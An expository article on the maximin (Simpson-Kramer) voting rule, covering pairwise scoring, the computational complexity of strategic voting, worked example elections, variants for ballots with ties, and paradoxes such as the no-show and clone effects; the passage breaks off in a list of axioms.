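# The maximin (Simpson-Kramer) voting rule: pairwise scoring, manipulation and elicitation

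## Rankings, strategic voting and computational hardness

The maximin rule, also known as the Simpson-Kramer rule, uses ballots on which voters rank the candidates. It compares candidates two at a time, scores each by their worst head-to-head result, and elects the one with the highest score. Social choice theory studies rules like this, which turn many people's preferences into one decision. Computational social choice, a younger field, studies how much calculation such rules require, both from officials counting the votes and from voters trying to exploit the rule.

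### Ballots and pairwise comparisons

A ranked ballot lists all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. The profile is the full list of ballots. For two candidates x and y, the pairwise count N(x,y) is the number of voters who rank x above y, and the margin D(x,y) is N(x,y) minus N(y,x). Since each of the n voters ranks every candidate, N(x,y) and N(y,x) add up to n, and D(x,y) = 2N(x,y) − n. Counts and margins therefore carry the same information.

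Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, give a simplified version of an example that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1788. Eleven voters rank three candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Peter | Paul | James |
| 3 | Paul | James | Peter |
| 2 | Paul | Peter | James |
| 2 | James | Peter | Paul |

Paul has the most first places, five against Peter's four, and would win under plurality, which counts only first places. But N(Peter, Paul) is 6, a margin of 1, and N(Peter, James) is also 6, so a majority prefers Peter to each of the other candidates, which makes him the Condorcet winner. The majority need not be the same each time. Here, the two voters who put James first support Peter against Paul but oppose him against James.

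A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Suppose two more voters rank James first, Peter second and Paul third. Now Peter beats Paul 8 to 5, Paul beats James 9 to 4, and James beats Peter 7 to 6. This is a majority cycle. The smallest example has three voters, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is cyclic even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

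The three-voter cycle is also symmetrical. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three ballots in a different order. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must therefore declare a three-way tie. Maximin does, since each candidate's smallest pairwise count is 1.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Voters sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives the example of a plurality election among a, b and c, with ties broken alphabetically. One voter will put a first and another b. The third voter prefers c to b and b to a. If she votes sincerely, all three candidates tie and a, her least favourite, wins, but if she puts b first, b wins. An insincere ballot that gets the voter an outcome she prefers is called a manipulation, a term that implies no moral judgment here.

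Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost every voting rule is open to manipulation, meaning that in at least one profile, at least one voter gains by submitting a false ranking. Their theorem covers any rule that lets every voter submit any ranking, always selects exactly one winner, and has at least three candidates who can each win under some profile. The only exceptions among these rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets her favourite among the possible winners.

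Majority voting is immune to strategic voting when there are only two possible outcomes, because voting for the candidate one likes less can never help. Immunity is also possible when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be placed on a common line, say from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. A rule that picks the median voter's favourite then gives nobody a reason to lie.

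Ties arise naturally, so one could drop the requirement of a single winner, but preventing manipulation may then require very large ties. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved a theorem in 2000 about rules that may declare ties, treat voters alike and allow any of three or more candidates to win outright. If neither an optimist, who judges a tied set by the member she likes best, nor a pessimist, who judges it by the member she likes least, can manipulate such a rule, the winning set must always include every candidate whom anybody ranks first. In a large election, that could be nearly everyone on the ballot. If another procedure then reduces the tied set to one winner, the original theorem applies to the combination.

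The proof that Brandt and colleagues present relies heavily on majority cycles. A group of voters is called dictating if a candidate can never win when the whole group ranks some other candidate higher. Under a rule that meets the theorem's conditions and resists manipulation, the group of all voters is dictating. Suppose a dictating group is split into two parts, Y and Z. Everyone in Y votes ABC, everyone in Z votes CAB, and everyone outside the group votes BCA, with any further candidates ranked below these three. This is the three-voter cycle again, with blocs in place of individuals. B cannot win, because the whole group ranks A above B. If A wins, only Y ranks the winner above C. If C wins, only Z ranks the winner above B. Either way, one part has blocked a candidate against everyone else's wishes, and one can then derive that this part is itself dictating. Repeating the split eventually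 leaves a single voter, who is the dictator.

These results show that a manipulable profile exists, but not how many there are. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later proved a lower bound, which Conitzer and Walsh describe as apparently the gold standard for such results. If a rule differs from every non-manipulable rule on at least a fraction ε of profiles, the probability that a randomly drawn profile is manipulable is at least one divided by some polynomial in the number of voters, the number of candidates and 1/ε. This probability therefore cannot shrink exponentially as elections grow, though it can still be small in a large electorate.

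Even when a profitable lie exists, a voter may not find it. To be certain of success, she has to know how the others will vote, be sure that none of them will also change their ranking, and work out which false ranking will succeed. Whether a manipulation exists, whether anyone can compute it efficiently, and whether the voter knows enough to find it are separate questions, and a rule can do well on one and badly on another.

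### Difficulty as a barrier

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed that if no reasonable rule can prevent manipulation in principle, a good rule might still make it too laborious to calculate in practice. They wanted rules that are "easy to use but hard to abuse", and compared this to cryptography, where reading a message should be easy for its recipient and hard for everyone else. They assumed that the manipulator knows every other ballot, which is unrealistic, but they reasoned that anyone trying to protect an election should make the most conservative assumptions.

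They found a rule with the property they wanted, a variant of one that chess federations use to break ties. Their paper also lists maximin among the rules without this property, for which a simple greedy procedure quickly finds a manipulation by a single voter if one exists.

The formal manipulation problem is to decide, given a candidate c and everyone else's ballots, whether the manipulator can cast a ballot that makes c win. It is slightly narrower than everyday strategic voting because it leaves out the manipulator's own preferences. This omission matters little, since a voter who can solve the problem for each candidate can pick the one she most prefers among those she can make win. In the coalitional version, several manipulators try to elect c, and their number is part of the input.

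One way to answer is to try every ranking. Five candidates can be ranked in only 120 ways, but 20 can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube. By this definition, trying every ranking is inefficient, though computing all the pairwise counts in an election is efficient.

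P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved efficiently. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer can be checked efficiently, given the right evidence. Manipulation is in NP whenever the rule itself is easy to run, because the evidence is a ballot, which one can check by counting the votes. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would yield efficient methods for all of them.

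The class coNP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a "no" answer has short evidence. One example is whether candidate c wins however the missing parts of the ballots are filled in. A single completion in which c loses proves that the answer is no, whereas a yes seems to require checking every completion. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in coNP, and an efficient algorithm for one would also make every problem in NP easy.

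Hardness results about voting are conditional on P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. A week earlier, he had explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, does not settle the problem.

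### How a reduction works

A reduction proves a voting problem hard by efficiently translating a problem already known to be hard into an election. Conitzer and Walsh give a short reduction for the veto rule, under which the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last wins. Votes carry weights, as at a shareholders' meeting. The known hard problem is PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

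The numbers 3, 2 and 1 can be turned into an election with candidates a, b and c. One voter, of weight 5, has already ranked a last. Three manipulators want a to win, and their weights are double the original numbers: 6, 4 and 2. Since a has 5 against it, b and c must each end up with more than 5 against them. The manipulators' weights are all even and total 12, so they must put exactly 6 against each rival. They can do this because 3 = 2 + 1. If the numbers were 4, 1 and 1, the weights would be 8, 2 and 2, which can't be divided into two equal halves, so a would lose.

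The same construction works for any list with an even sum. Anyone with an efficient method for manipulating weighted veto elections could therefore use it to solve PARTITION and, through PARTITION, every other problem in NP. The proof must rewrite the known hard problem as an election. Rewriting the election as a hard problem would prove nothing, since one can also rewrite easy problems as hard ones.

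### Versions of the problem

The way a rule treats ties often matters, but it makes no difference in the veto construction because candidate a never ends up in a tie. In the unique-winner version of a problem, the manipulators succeed only if their candidate wins alone. In the co-winner version, tying for first place is enough, as if ties always broke in their favour. Under the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, A is a maximin co-winner but not a unique winner.

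Whether a problem is hard can depend on whether the goal is a unique winner or a co-winner, so a hardness result is incomplete unless it specifies the version. Copeland's rule, for example, scores candidates by the number of head-to-head contests they win, and its variants award different amounts for a draw. Conitzer and Walsh report that, with three candidates and weighted votes, it is NP-hard for a coalition to make a candidate the unique winner if a draw earns 0 points, and easy for any other value. They also report that making a candidate a co-winner is easy if a draw earns 1 point and NP-hard otherwise.

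The difficulty of manipulation also depends on the goal. A constructive manipulator wants a particular candidate to win, while a destructive one wants a particular candidate to lose. When the rule always names one winner, the destructive problem is never much harder than the constructive one, because one can solve it by checking whether any of the other candidates can win. It may also be far easier. In the weighted veto election, manipulators who want candidate *a* to win must balance the weights of their vetoes against two rivals. If they want *a* to lose, they can all rank *a* last, and if that fails, no other votes would have worked.

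### Worst cases and typical elections

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every method for an NP-hard problem either takes superpolynomial time on some family of inputs or sometimes gives wrong answers. Those inputs may look nothing like a real election. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this at the outset. Their theorem shows that some manipulable elections are hard to manipulate, but not how many. They pointed out that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it does not establish how many elections are manipulable. They also granted that good shortcuts for manipulators would weaken the practical side of their idea.

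Researchers have since found such shortcuts. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, computing a manipulation is NP-hard even for one voter. Yet Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm for this problem whose running time grows roughly as 1.62 to the power of the number of candidates, multiplied by the number of voters. For 20 candidates, the first factor is about 15,500, far below 2.4 quintillion. In Walsh's experiments, the algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of candidates. He also tested weighted veto elections, the subject of the reduction above, and could easily find a manipulation or prove that none existed, except in rather artificial, finely balanced cases. This fits the theory, because PARTITION can be solved efficiently unless the numbers, here the weights, are large.

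When votes are unweighted and the number of candidates is fixed, manipulation is never hard in the formal sense for a rule that treats voters alike and is easy to run. Only the number of manipulators casting each ranking matters, so 100 manipulators facing three candidates have about 97 million combinations to check, and that figure grows only polynomially with the number of manipulators. Hardness results for unweighted votes therefore concern elections in which the number of candidates can grow without limit.

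An efficient algorithm works on every input, so finding one removes the computational barrier for the problem it solves. A hardness result does not settle whether typical cases are hard. That takes experiments or a theorem about some distribution of profiles, and either can mislead if the distribution is unrealistic. Drawing rankings uniformly at random is convenient but unrealistic, because real preferences have structure. When preferences are single-peaked, manipulation often becomes easier to compute, though not under every rule.

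## How maximin scores are computed from pairwise counts

Whether a manipulation of maximin succeeds depends only on the pairwise counts, because the rule takes nothing else from the ballots. Each candidate x has a count N(x,y) against every opponent y, and the smallest of these is x's maximin score:

score(x) = min N(x,y), over all y other than x.

The candidate with the highest score wins. Bubboloni, Diss and Gori (2018) call a candidate's score the Simpson score in *Extensions of the Simpson voting rule to the committee selection setting*.

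Other authors define the score as the smallest margin D(x,y). When every voter ranks every candidate, the two definitions pick the same winner. Since D(x,y) = 2N(x,y) − n, and n is the same for every pair, a larger count always means a larger margin. The opponent who gives x its smallest count therefore also gives x its smallest margin, and

min D(x,y) = 2 · min N(x,y) − n.

Doubling every score and subtracting the same n leaves the candidates in the same order.

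A Condorcet winner has more than n/2 votes in every contest, so its score is above n/2. Every other candidate loses to it and scores below n/2, so maximin elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The scores need close study only when there is no Condorcet winner.

### A nine-voter election

Nine voters rank four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | D A B C |
| 1 | A B C D |
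| 1 | D B C A |
| 2 | B C A D |
| 1 | D C A B |
| 2 | C A B D |

Maximin scores come from a table of pairwise counts, in which N(A,B) is the number of voters who rank A above B. Here N(A,B) is 6, from two voters with the ranking DABC, one with ABCD, one with DCAB and two with CABD. The other three voters rank B above A, so N(B,A) is 3. A candidate's maximin score is the smallest count in its row, and the candidate with the largest score wins.

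| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Smallest count | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| B | 3 | – | 6 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | – | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | −1 |

D wins even though it is a Condorcet loser, losing 4 to 5 to every other candidate. A, B and C form a majority cycle, and each loses one contest by 3 to 6. Under maximin, that single heavy defeat counts for more than D's three narrow ones. Levin and Nalebuff (1995), in *An Introduction to Vote-Counting Schemes*, give a similar example in which the winner loses 49 to 51 to everyone. They also point out that adding up each row, instead of taking its minimum, gives the Borda score. In the nine-voter election, A, B and C would each have a Borda score of 14 and D would have 12, so the maximin winner would come last.

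Maximin scores take little computation. With n voters and m candidates, each ballot contains m(m−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so filling in the table takes on the order of nm² steps. Finding the row minima takes about m² more, and comparing the scores about m. The nine-voter election involves 54 comparisons. An election with 20 million voters and ten candidates would involve 900 million, which a computer can still handle easily. Polling stations can also fill in their own tables and add them together, since every count is a sum over voters.

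Several candidates may share the highest score. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) notes that the proportion of profiles with such a tie goes to zero as the number of voters grows, but a tie is a real possibility in a small election. One natural tie-break compares the tied candidates' second-smallest margins, then their third-smallest, and so on. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) studies it under the name leximin.

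### The score as a number of missing ballots

A maximin score also measures how far a candidate is from being a Condorcet winner. Holliday and Pacuit explain that the maximin winner is the candidate who would need the fewest additional voters to become the Condorcet winner.

A ballot that ranks x first helps x most, because it raises each of x's margins by 1, the most any single ballot can. Suppose x's smallest margin is d ≤ 0. After k such ballots, the smallest margin is d + k, and x becomes the Condorcet winner once this reaches 1. So x needs 1 − d extra ballots, or n + 1 − 2 · score(x) in terms of counts.

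In the nine-voter election, D would need two more voters who rank it first to beat every other candidate 6 to 5. A, B and C would each need four such voters to beat all their rivals.

Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, describes two other ways to measure the distance. Young's rule counts how many voters one must remove before a candidate becomes the Condorcet winner, and Dodgson's rule counts how many swaps of neighbouring candidates one must make on existing ballots. He notes that both can be hard to calculate even for modern computers. The number of added ballots needed is easy to calculate because a ballot with x in first place helps x equally against every rival. Removing a voter may help x against one rival and hurt it against another, so Young's rule requires a search for the right group to remove.

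### Condorcet, Simpson and Kramer

In his 1785 essay, Condorcet proposed a way to resolve a majority cycle among three candidates. Brandt and colleagues quote his proposal that when the three majority views contradict each other, one should follow the two that are "most probable", meaning the two with the largest majorities.

In the thirteen-voter cycle of Peter, Paul and James, the narrowest majority is the 7 to 6 for James over Peter. Condorcet says to ignore it, which leaves Peter unbeaten. Peter also wins under maximin, with a score of 6 against 5 for Paul and 4 for James. The two methods agree in any three-way cycle because each candidate loses exactly once, so ignoring the narrowest majority removes the only loss of the candidate who lost by the least. Many later rules, including Young's and Dodgson's, also agree with maximin when there are three candidates.

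Condorcet's intentions are unclear for elections with four or more candidates. His general rule, as Levin and Nalebuff quote it, was to accept the majorities one after another, "beginning with those possessing the largest". In the nine-voter election, the largest majorities are the three 6-to-3 results, which form a cycle. Nicolaus Tideman later suggested skipping any result that would complete a cycle, a rule known as ranked pairs. In this election, ranked pairs puts D last and A, B or C first, depending on how one orders the three equal majorities. The claim that Condorcet invented maximin is therefore sound for three candidates, but only one reading among several for larger elections.

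Duncan Black described the general rule in 1958 without recommending it. The name Simpson-Kramer refers to P. B. Simpson and Gerald Kramer, who later arrived at the rule independently. Simpson's 1969 article, *On Defining Areas of Voter Choice*, discussed Gordon Tullock's views on stable voting, and Kramer's 1977 article, *A dynamical model of political equilibrium*, was about party competition.

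*Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model* (Tovey, 1992) describes Kramer's result. The model places each voter at a point in a space of possible policies, and each voter prefers whichever proposal is closer. Two parties take turns, each answering the other's current proposal with the one that would win the most votes against it. The alternatives are all the points in the space instead of a short list of candidates, but each point can still be scored by the number of votes the strongest rival proposal would get against it. The points with the lowest score form the minmax set. Kramer showed that the parties' successive proposals converge to this set, even though neither party is aiming for it. His model gave a reason to expect such outcomes from ordinary vote-seeking, apart from any argument that they are fair.

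Tovey found two weaknesses in this. First, the parties might never get close to the minmax set. Suppose a party's best answer to proposal x is y, which wins the voters on y's side of the boundary halfway between x and y. If the party proposes the midpoint of x and y instead, the boundary moves closer to x, so the party keeps all those votes. The midpoint is therefore an equally good answer, and a cautious party might prefer it, so the steps could keep getting smaller. Second, if a proposal did land inside the set, the next one would leave it. Tovey could guarantee arrival within a fixed number of steps only by changing the process to require a minimum distance between proposals and a supermajority for each change, along with a condition on how the voters are spread out.

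A candidate's maximin score also determines how large a supermajority requirement would make them unbeatable as an incumbent. The maximin winner is the candidate with the lowest such requirement. In the nine-voter election, D would keep office against any challenger if replacing an incumbent took at least six votes. A, B and C would each lose to someone under that rule and would be safe only if the requirement rose to seven.

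Maximin and minimax are two names for the same rule. With complete rankings, the votes against x in a contest are n minus the votes for x, so the candidate with the largest minimum support also has the smallest maximum opposition. Levin and Nalebuff call the rule "min-max". Holliday and Pacuit call it "Minimax" and score candidates by their worst loss, so lower scores are better. The rule attracted little praise for decades. Darlington argues that it is the best available system for electing a chief executive. He reports that the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a website that had run over 13,000 nongovernmental elections and polls since 2003, made minimax its default in 2017.

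### Ballots with ties or missing candidates

Many organisations let voters rank candidates as equal or leave some out. The usual convention places omitted candidates below all the ranked ones and tied with each other. A voter who is indifferent between x and y adds nothing to N(x,y) or N(y,x), so the two counts add up to less than n. The shortfall differs from pair to pair, so the proof that counts and margins pick the same winner no longer holds.

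There are three common ways to measure how badly x does against y. In each case, the candidate whose worst result is smallest wins.

- Pairwise opposition uses N(y,x), the number of voters who rank y above x, whichever of them wins the contest.
- Winning votes also uses N(y,x), but only if y beats x. Otherwise the result is 0.
- Margins uses N(y,x) − N(x,y).

These scoring methods can produce three different winners from the same ballots. Suppose that of 21 voters, six rank CAB, one ranks CBA, five list only A, and nine list only B. A beats B by 11 to 10. B beats C by 9 to 7, with five voters indifferent. C beats A by 7 to 5, with nine indifferent.

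| Measure | Worst result for A | Worst result for B | Worst result for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise opposition | 10 | 11 | 9 | C |
| Winning votes | 7 | 11 | 9 | A |
| Margins | 2 | 1 | 2 | B |

B wins on margins because its only defeat, to A, was by a single vote. But all 21 voters took part in that contest, so B had 11 votes against it, more than any other candidate had in a single contest. A's defeat by C involved only seven opposing votes. Pairwise opposition also counts the ten votes for B against A, even though A won that contest. It can therefore fail to elect a candidate who beats everyone else, if one of the victories was close and many voters took part.

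The three measures agree when all rankings are complete. A candidate then loses a contest only if more than n/2 voters rank its opponent higher, so if it lost any contests, its largest opposing count comes from one of them.

Levin and Nalebuff also mention splitting an indifferent voter's support, with half a vote going to each candidate. This is equivalent to the margins variant. The adjusted counts for x and y add up to n, so the adjusted count for x is (n + D(x,y))/2, and the candidate with the highest minimum count also has the highest minimum margin.

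Darlington prefers margins to winning votes. He imagines 1,000 voters, with A losing to B by 499 to 500 and C losing to D by 0 to 499. Winning votes treats A's defeat as worse, which he finds ridiculous. He concedes that margins also has awkward cases, since it ranks a loss by 494 to 506 as worse than a loss by 0 to 10. In his simulation of 10,000 elections, the margins winner was closer to the centre of opinion 2,556 times and the winning-votes winner 1,397 times. This is evidence for margins if the aim is to elect centrists, but someone who cares more about how many people oppose the winner could reasonably discount it.

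### From a table of margins back to ballots

One can also start with a table of margins and look for ballots that produce it. If the ballots are complete rankings, the table must be antisymmetric, meaning that D(y,x) = −D(x,y), and its entries must be all even or all odd, because D = 2N − n has the same parity as n. Every table of whole numbers that meets these two conditions comes from some profile, a result that goes back to McGarvey in 1953 and Debord in 1987.

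Each pair of ballots in the construction raises the margin of one candidate, x, over another, y, by 2 and leaves all other margins unchanged. The first ballot ranks x first, y second and the others in any order. The second ranks the others in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both ballots rank x above y, but they disagree on every other comparison and so cancel out. Repeating this for each pair of candidates as needed produces any table of even margins. For a table of odd margins, the construction starts with a single arbitrary ballot, which makes every margin 1 or −1. The remaining differences are all even, so pairs of ballots can supply them.

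This method gives a different set of ballots for the nine-voter election. The first ballot is ABCD. Adding ABCD and DCAB raises A's margin over B from 1 to the required 3, and adding BCAD and DABC does the same for B's margin over C. C's margin over A must rise from −1 to 3, which takes two copies each of CABD and DBCA. A, B and C already beat D by the required margin of 1. The resulting nine ballots have the same pairwise table as the original nine, so every candidate's maximin score is unchanged, even though only one voter now ranks B first instead of two.

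Hardness proofs rely on this lemma. A reduction must produce actual ballots, and writing suitable ones by hand would be tedious because each ballot affects every pair of candidates. With the lemma, one can choose the margins instead. In *Complexity of unweighted coalitional manipulation under some common voting rules*, Xia, Conitzer and colleagues study how a coalition can manipulate maximin. They specify the margins among the honest voters and use the lemma to conclude that a matching profile exists.

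A reduction must run efficiently, so the lemma must also limit the number of ballots. In the version that Xia and colleagues use, that number grows at most in proportion to the sum of the margins. The ballots are therefore few enough to write out when the margins are small, and in their proof the largest margin is four times the number of manipulators. The lemma gives no control over which rankings appear, so a proof that depends on it may not apply to electorates with structured preferences, such as single-peaked ones.

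### How few comparisons prove that a candidate won

The full pairwise table proves who won, but usually contains more information than the proof needs. In *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) worked out how much can be left out. They treat one voter's preference between two candidates as a single fact. A minimal support for a winner w is a set of these facts that guarantees w at least a tie for first place, whatever the remaining preferences are. Removing any fact from the set breaks the guarantee.

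For maximin, such a proof needs to show that w's score is at least some number t, and that no rival's score is higher than t. The first part takes t votes for w against each rival. For the second, each rival must have at least n − t votes against it in some contest, whether against w or anyone else. Together that makes t + (n − t) = n facts per rival. There is a saving when w itself has at least n − t votes against a rival, because those votes can serve both purposes. Contet and colleagues proved that the smallest support has exactly

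n(m − 1) − t · k

facts, where t is w's score or n/2 rounded down, whichever is less, and k is the number of rivals against whom w has at least n − t votes.

In the nine-voter election, t is 4. D never gets five votes against anyone, so k is 0 and the smallest support has 27 of the 54 comparisons: four votes for D against each of A, B and C, and five votes each for A over B, B over C and C over A. These comparisons show that D's score is at least 4 and that no other candidate's score can be more than 4. Proving that D is the only winner takes three more comparisons, a sixth vote each for A over B, B over C and C over A, which reduce the highest possible score for A, B and C to 3.

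A Condorcet winner is easier to certify than D. With nine voters and four candidates, it is enough to show that five voters prefer the winner to each of its three rivals, which takes 15 facts in total. No maximin winner in an election of this size requires fewer facts than that, and none requires more than D. For the Borda rule, the smallest support in an election of this size has between 21 and 39 facts.

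A support can be minimal without being the smallest. Contet and colleagues give an election with five voters and four candidates in which one minimal support has nine facts and another has 13. The larger one guarantees the winner a lower score and compensates with comparisons among the losers. Given the pairwise table, their algorithm finds a smallest support in time roughly proportional to the square of the number of candidates.

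Their count treats each comparison as independent of the others, as in a sports league where any team may beat any other. But on a ranked ballot, a voter who ranks D above A and A above B also ranks D above B, so there is no need to ask her about that pair. Recording which voter holds which preference might therefore allow a proof of D's victory with fewer than 27 answers.

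## What follows from judging a candidate by its worst comparison

A maximin score depends on a single contest, the candidate's worst. Most of the rule's strengths and weaknesses follow from this.

### Condorcet winners and raised candidates

Maximin is Condorcet consistent, meaning that it always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. It is also monotonic, meaning that raising a winner on a ballot never makes it lose. Suppose a voter moves the winner w above some rivals and leaves the other candidates in the same order. The counts for w against those rivals rise and its other counts stay the same, so its score cannot fall. Those rivals' counts against w fall and no other counts change, so no rival's score can rise. If the voter moves w from last place to first, w gains a vote against every rival, so its score rises by one, which breaks any tie in its favour.

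### Condorcet losers and the Smith set

Maximin ignores how many contests a candidate loses, so a Condorcet loser can win, as D did in the nine-voter election. This takes at least four candidates. With only three, the Condorcet loser loses to both rivals, and at least one rival does not lose to the other. That rival has no defeats, so it scores higher than the Condorcet loser. With four, the three rivals can beat one another in a cycle, so that each has a defeat.

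The winner may even be the candidate whom a majority ranks last. Darlington discusses an example with 11 voters from a 2012 survey by Dan Felsenthal:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | D B A C |
| 3 | C B A D |
| 2 | D A C B |
| 2 | A C B D |
| 1 | B A C D |

In an election with 11 voters, six rank D last and five rank D first, so D loses to every other candidate by 5 to 6. But A loses to B by 4 to 7, B loses to C by 4 to 7, and C loses to A by 3 to 8. Maximin elects D because D's lowest score, 5, is higher than any other candidate's lowest score. If every voter reversed their ballot, D would be the Condorcet winner and would win again. Felsenthal rejects maximin because it can elect candidates like D.

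A broader form of the objection uses the Smith set, the smallest nonempty group of candidates whose members all beat everyone outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. In Felsenthal's example, the Smith set is {A, B, C}. Critics argue that the winner should always come from the Smith set, since a majority prefers each of its members to any outsider. Maximin elects an outsider when the outsider's worst defeat is smaller than every member's worst defeat. The outsider need not be a Condorcet loser. If a fifth candidate joined Felsenthal's example and everyone ranked that candidate last, D would beat the new candidate, and so would no longer be a Condorcet loser, but would still win.

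### Clones and spoilers

Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Candidates from the same party might come close to this. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or which other candidate wins if none of them does.

Maximin fails this test. Replacing a candidate x with several clones can hurt the group's chances but never help them. An outsider has the same count against each clone as it had against x, so its score does not change. Each clone keeps x's counts against outsiders, but it may have a lower count against another clone, which would reduce its score. In the nine-voter election, every voter ranks D either first or last, so A, B and C are clones. Any one or two of them would have defeated D, but all three together lose, so an organiser who controls nominations could exploit this.

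Maximin does resist a different kind of spoiler. Suppose a would win if b did not run, and a beats b head to head. Adding b gives a no new defeat and cannot improve any other candidate's worst result, so a still wins unless b itself does. Holliday and Pacuit call this immunity to spoilers. They cite two violations under instant runoff (the single transferable vote with one winner): the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House. The clone failure is compatible with this immunity because the extra clone beats the candidate who would otherwise have won. In the nine-voter election, C would win without B, but B beats C by 6 to 3.

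### When it pays to stay at home

A voter can also act strategically by not voting. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not cover this, since it concerns false rankings submitted by a fixed set of voters. A rule satisfies participation if no voter can get a better outcome by abstaining than by voting sincerely. A violation is called a no-show paradox.

Darlington gives a 19-voter example, credited to Hannu Nurmi:

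| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | D B C A |
| 4 | B C A D |
| 4 | C A B D |
| 3 | A D B C |
| 3 | A D C B |

B wins because its smallest margin, from its 8 to 11 defeat by D, is −3. The smallest margins for C, A and D are −5, −7 and −9. The four voters with the ranking CABD prefer A to B. If three of them stay at home, A wins with a smallest margin of −4, against −6 for B.

These voters rank A below its worst opponent, C, so each of their ballots lowers A's score by 1 in margin terms. They rank B above its worst opponent, D, so each ballot raises B's score by 1. They could do better still by leaving B and D off their ballots. If all four rank only C and A, in that order, C wins under the margins variant.

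With three candidates and a fixed order for breaking ties, a voter cannot get a worse winner by joining the election. Suppose a voter with the ranking xyz joins. Both of x's margins rise by 1 and both of z's fall by 1, so x's score rises by 1 and z's falls by 1. The score of y changes by at most 1. If x was winning, nobody can overtake it, because no score rises by more than x's. If y was winning, z cannot overtake it, because no score falls by more than z's. With four candidates, each voter has two in the middle, and her ballot can lower the score of the one she prefers while raising the score of the other.

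Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule that always selects a single winner violates participation when there are at least four candidates and at least 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number of voters to 12 by encoding the problem as a logical formula and having a computer search for a solution. They also found a Condorcet-consistent rule for four candidates that satisfies participation with up to 11 voters, so 12 is the exact threshold. This rule agrees with maximin in 99.8% of cases and, unlike maximin, never elects anyone outside the Smith set.

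Under maximin, no tie-breaking rule avoids the no-show paradox once there are at least four candidates and seven voters. The proof starts with a symmetrical six-voter profile. If the tie-break elects A or B, adding a seventh voter with the ranking ABCD makes C the winner. If it elects C or D, adding a seventh voter with the ranking DCBA makes B the winner. In both cases, the seventh voter prefers the original winner and would have done better by not voting.

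### The strong no-show paradox

In the cases above, the voters who got a worse result by voting had not ranked the original winner first. It would be stranger for a winner to lose because of an added ballot that ranks it first, and a rule that never allows this satisfies positive involvement. Maximin satisfies it with any number of candidates, because a ballot with x in first place raises x's smallest margin by 1 and raises no other candidate's by more than that. By the same reasoning, adding a ballot that ranks a losing candidate last can never make that candidate win.

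Many Condorcet-consistent rules fail this test, including ranked pairs. The winning-votes variant of maximin also fails it when ballots may contain ties, which Holliday and Pacuit regard as an argument for margins. Discarding every candidate outside the Smith set and applying maximin to the rest is the obvious fix for the Smith set problem, but the resulting rule fails the test too.

Positive involvement and Condorcet consistency together restrict who can win. Suppose a rule elects x even though y beats x by 7 votes and no candidate beats y by more than 3. Four new voters join, each ranking x first and y second. Now y beats x by 3 and every other candidate by at least 1, so y is the Condorcet winner and a Condorcet-consistent rule must elect it. Adding voters who rank x first has made x lose, which violates positive involvement.

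Holliday (2024), in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*, calls a candidate x defensible if, whenever some y beats x, some z beats y by at least as much. If y's supporters demand that y replace x, x's supporters can reply that the same argument would justify replacing y with z. Maximin winners are always defensible, because y's worst defeat is at least as bad as x's.

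Darlington argues that the ordinary no-show paradox is not a practical threat. In the 19-voter example, three voters must abstain to reverse the result, and they need to know almost exactly how everyone else will vote. If they are wrong, they waste their votes. This is a good answer to worries about planned abstention, but voters who turn out sincerely can still get a worse result than if they had stayed at home.

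### From May's theorem to three candidates

In 1952, Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two candidates that treats voters alike, treats candidates alike and responds positively to added support. Holliday and Pacuit extend this to three candidates. Their theorem uses the following axioms:

- Anonymity and neutrality: the names of voters and candidates make no difference.
- Weak positive responsiveness: if x wins or ties, and one voter moves x from last place to first, x wins alone.
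- Positive involvement: a new ballot with x in first place never makes x lose.
- Near immunity to spoilers: if x would be the only winner without y, and x beats y head to head, adding y cannot make x lose unless y wins.
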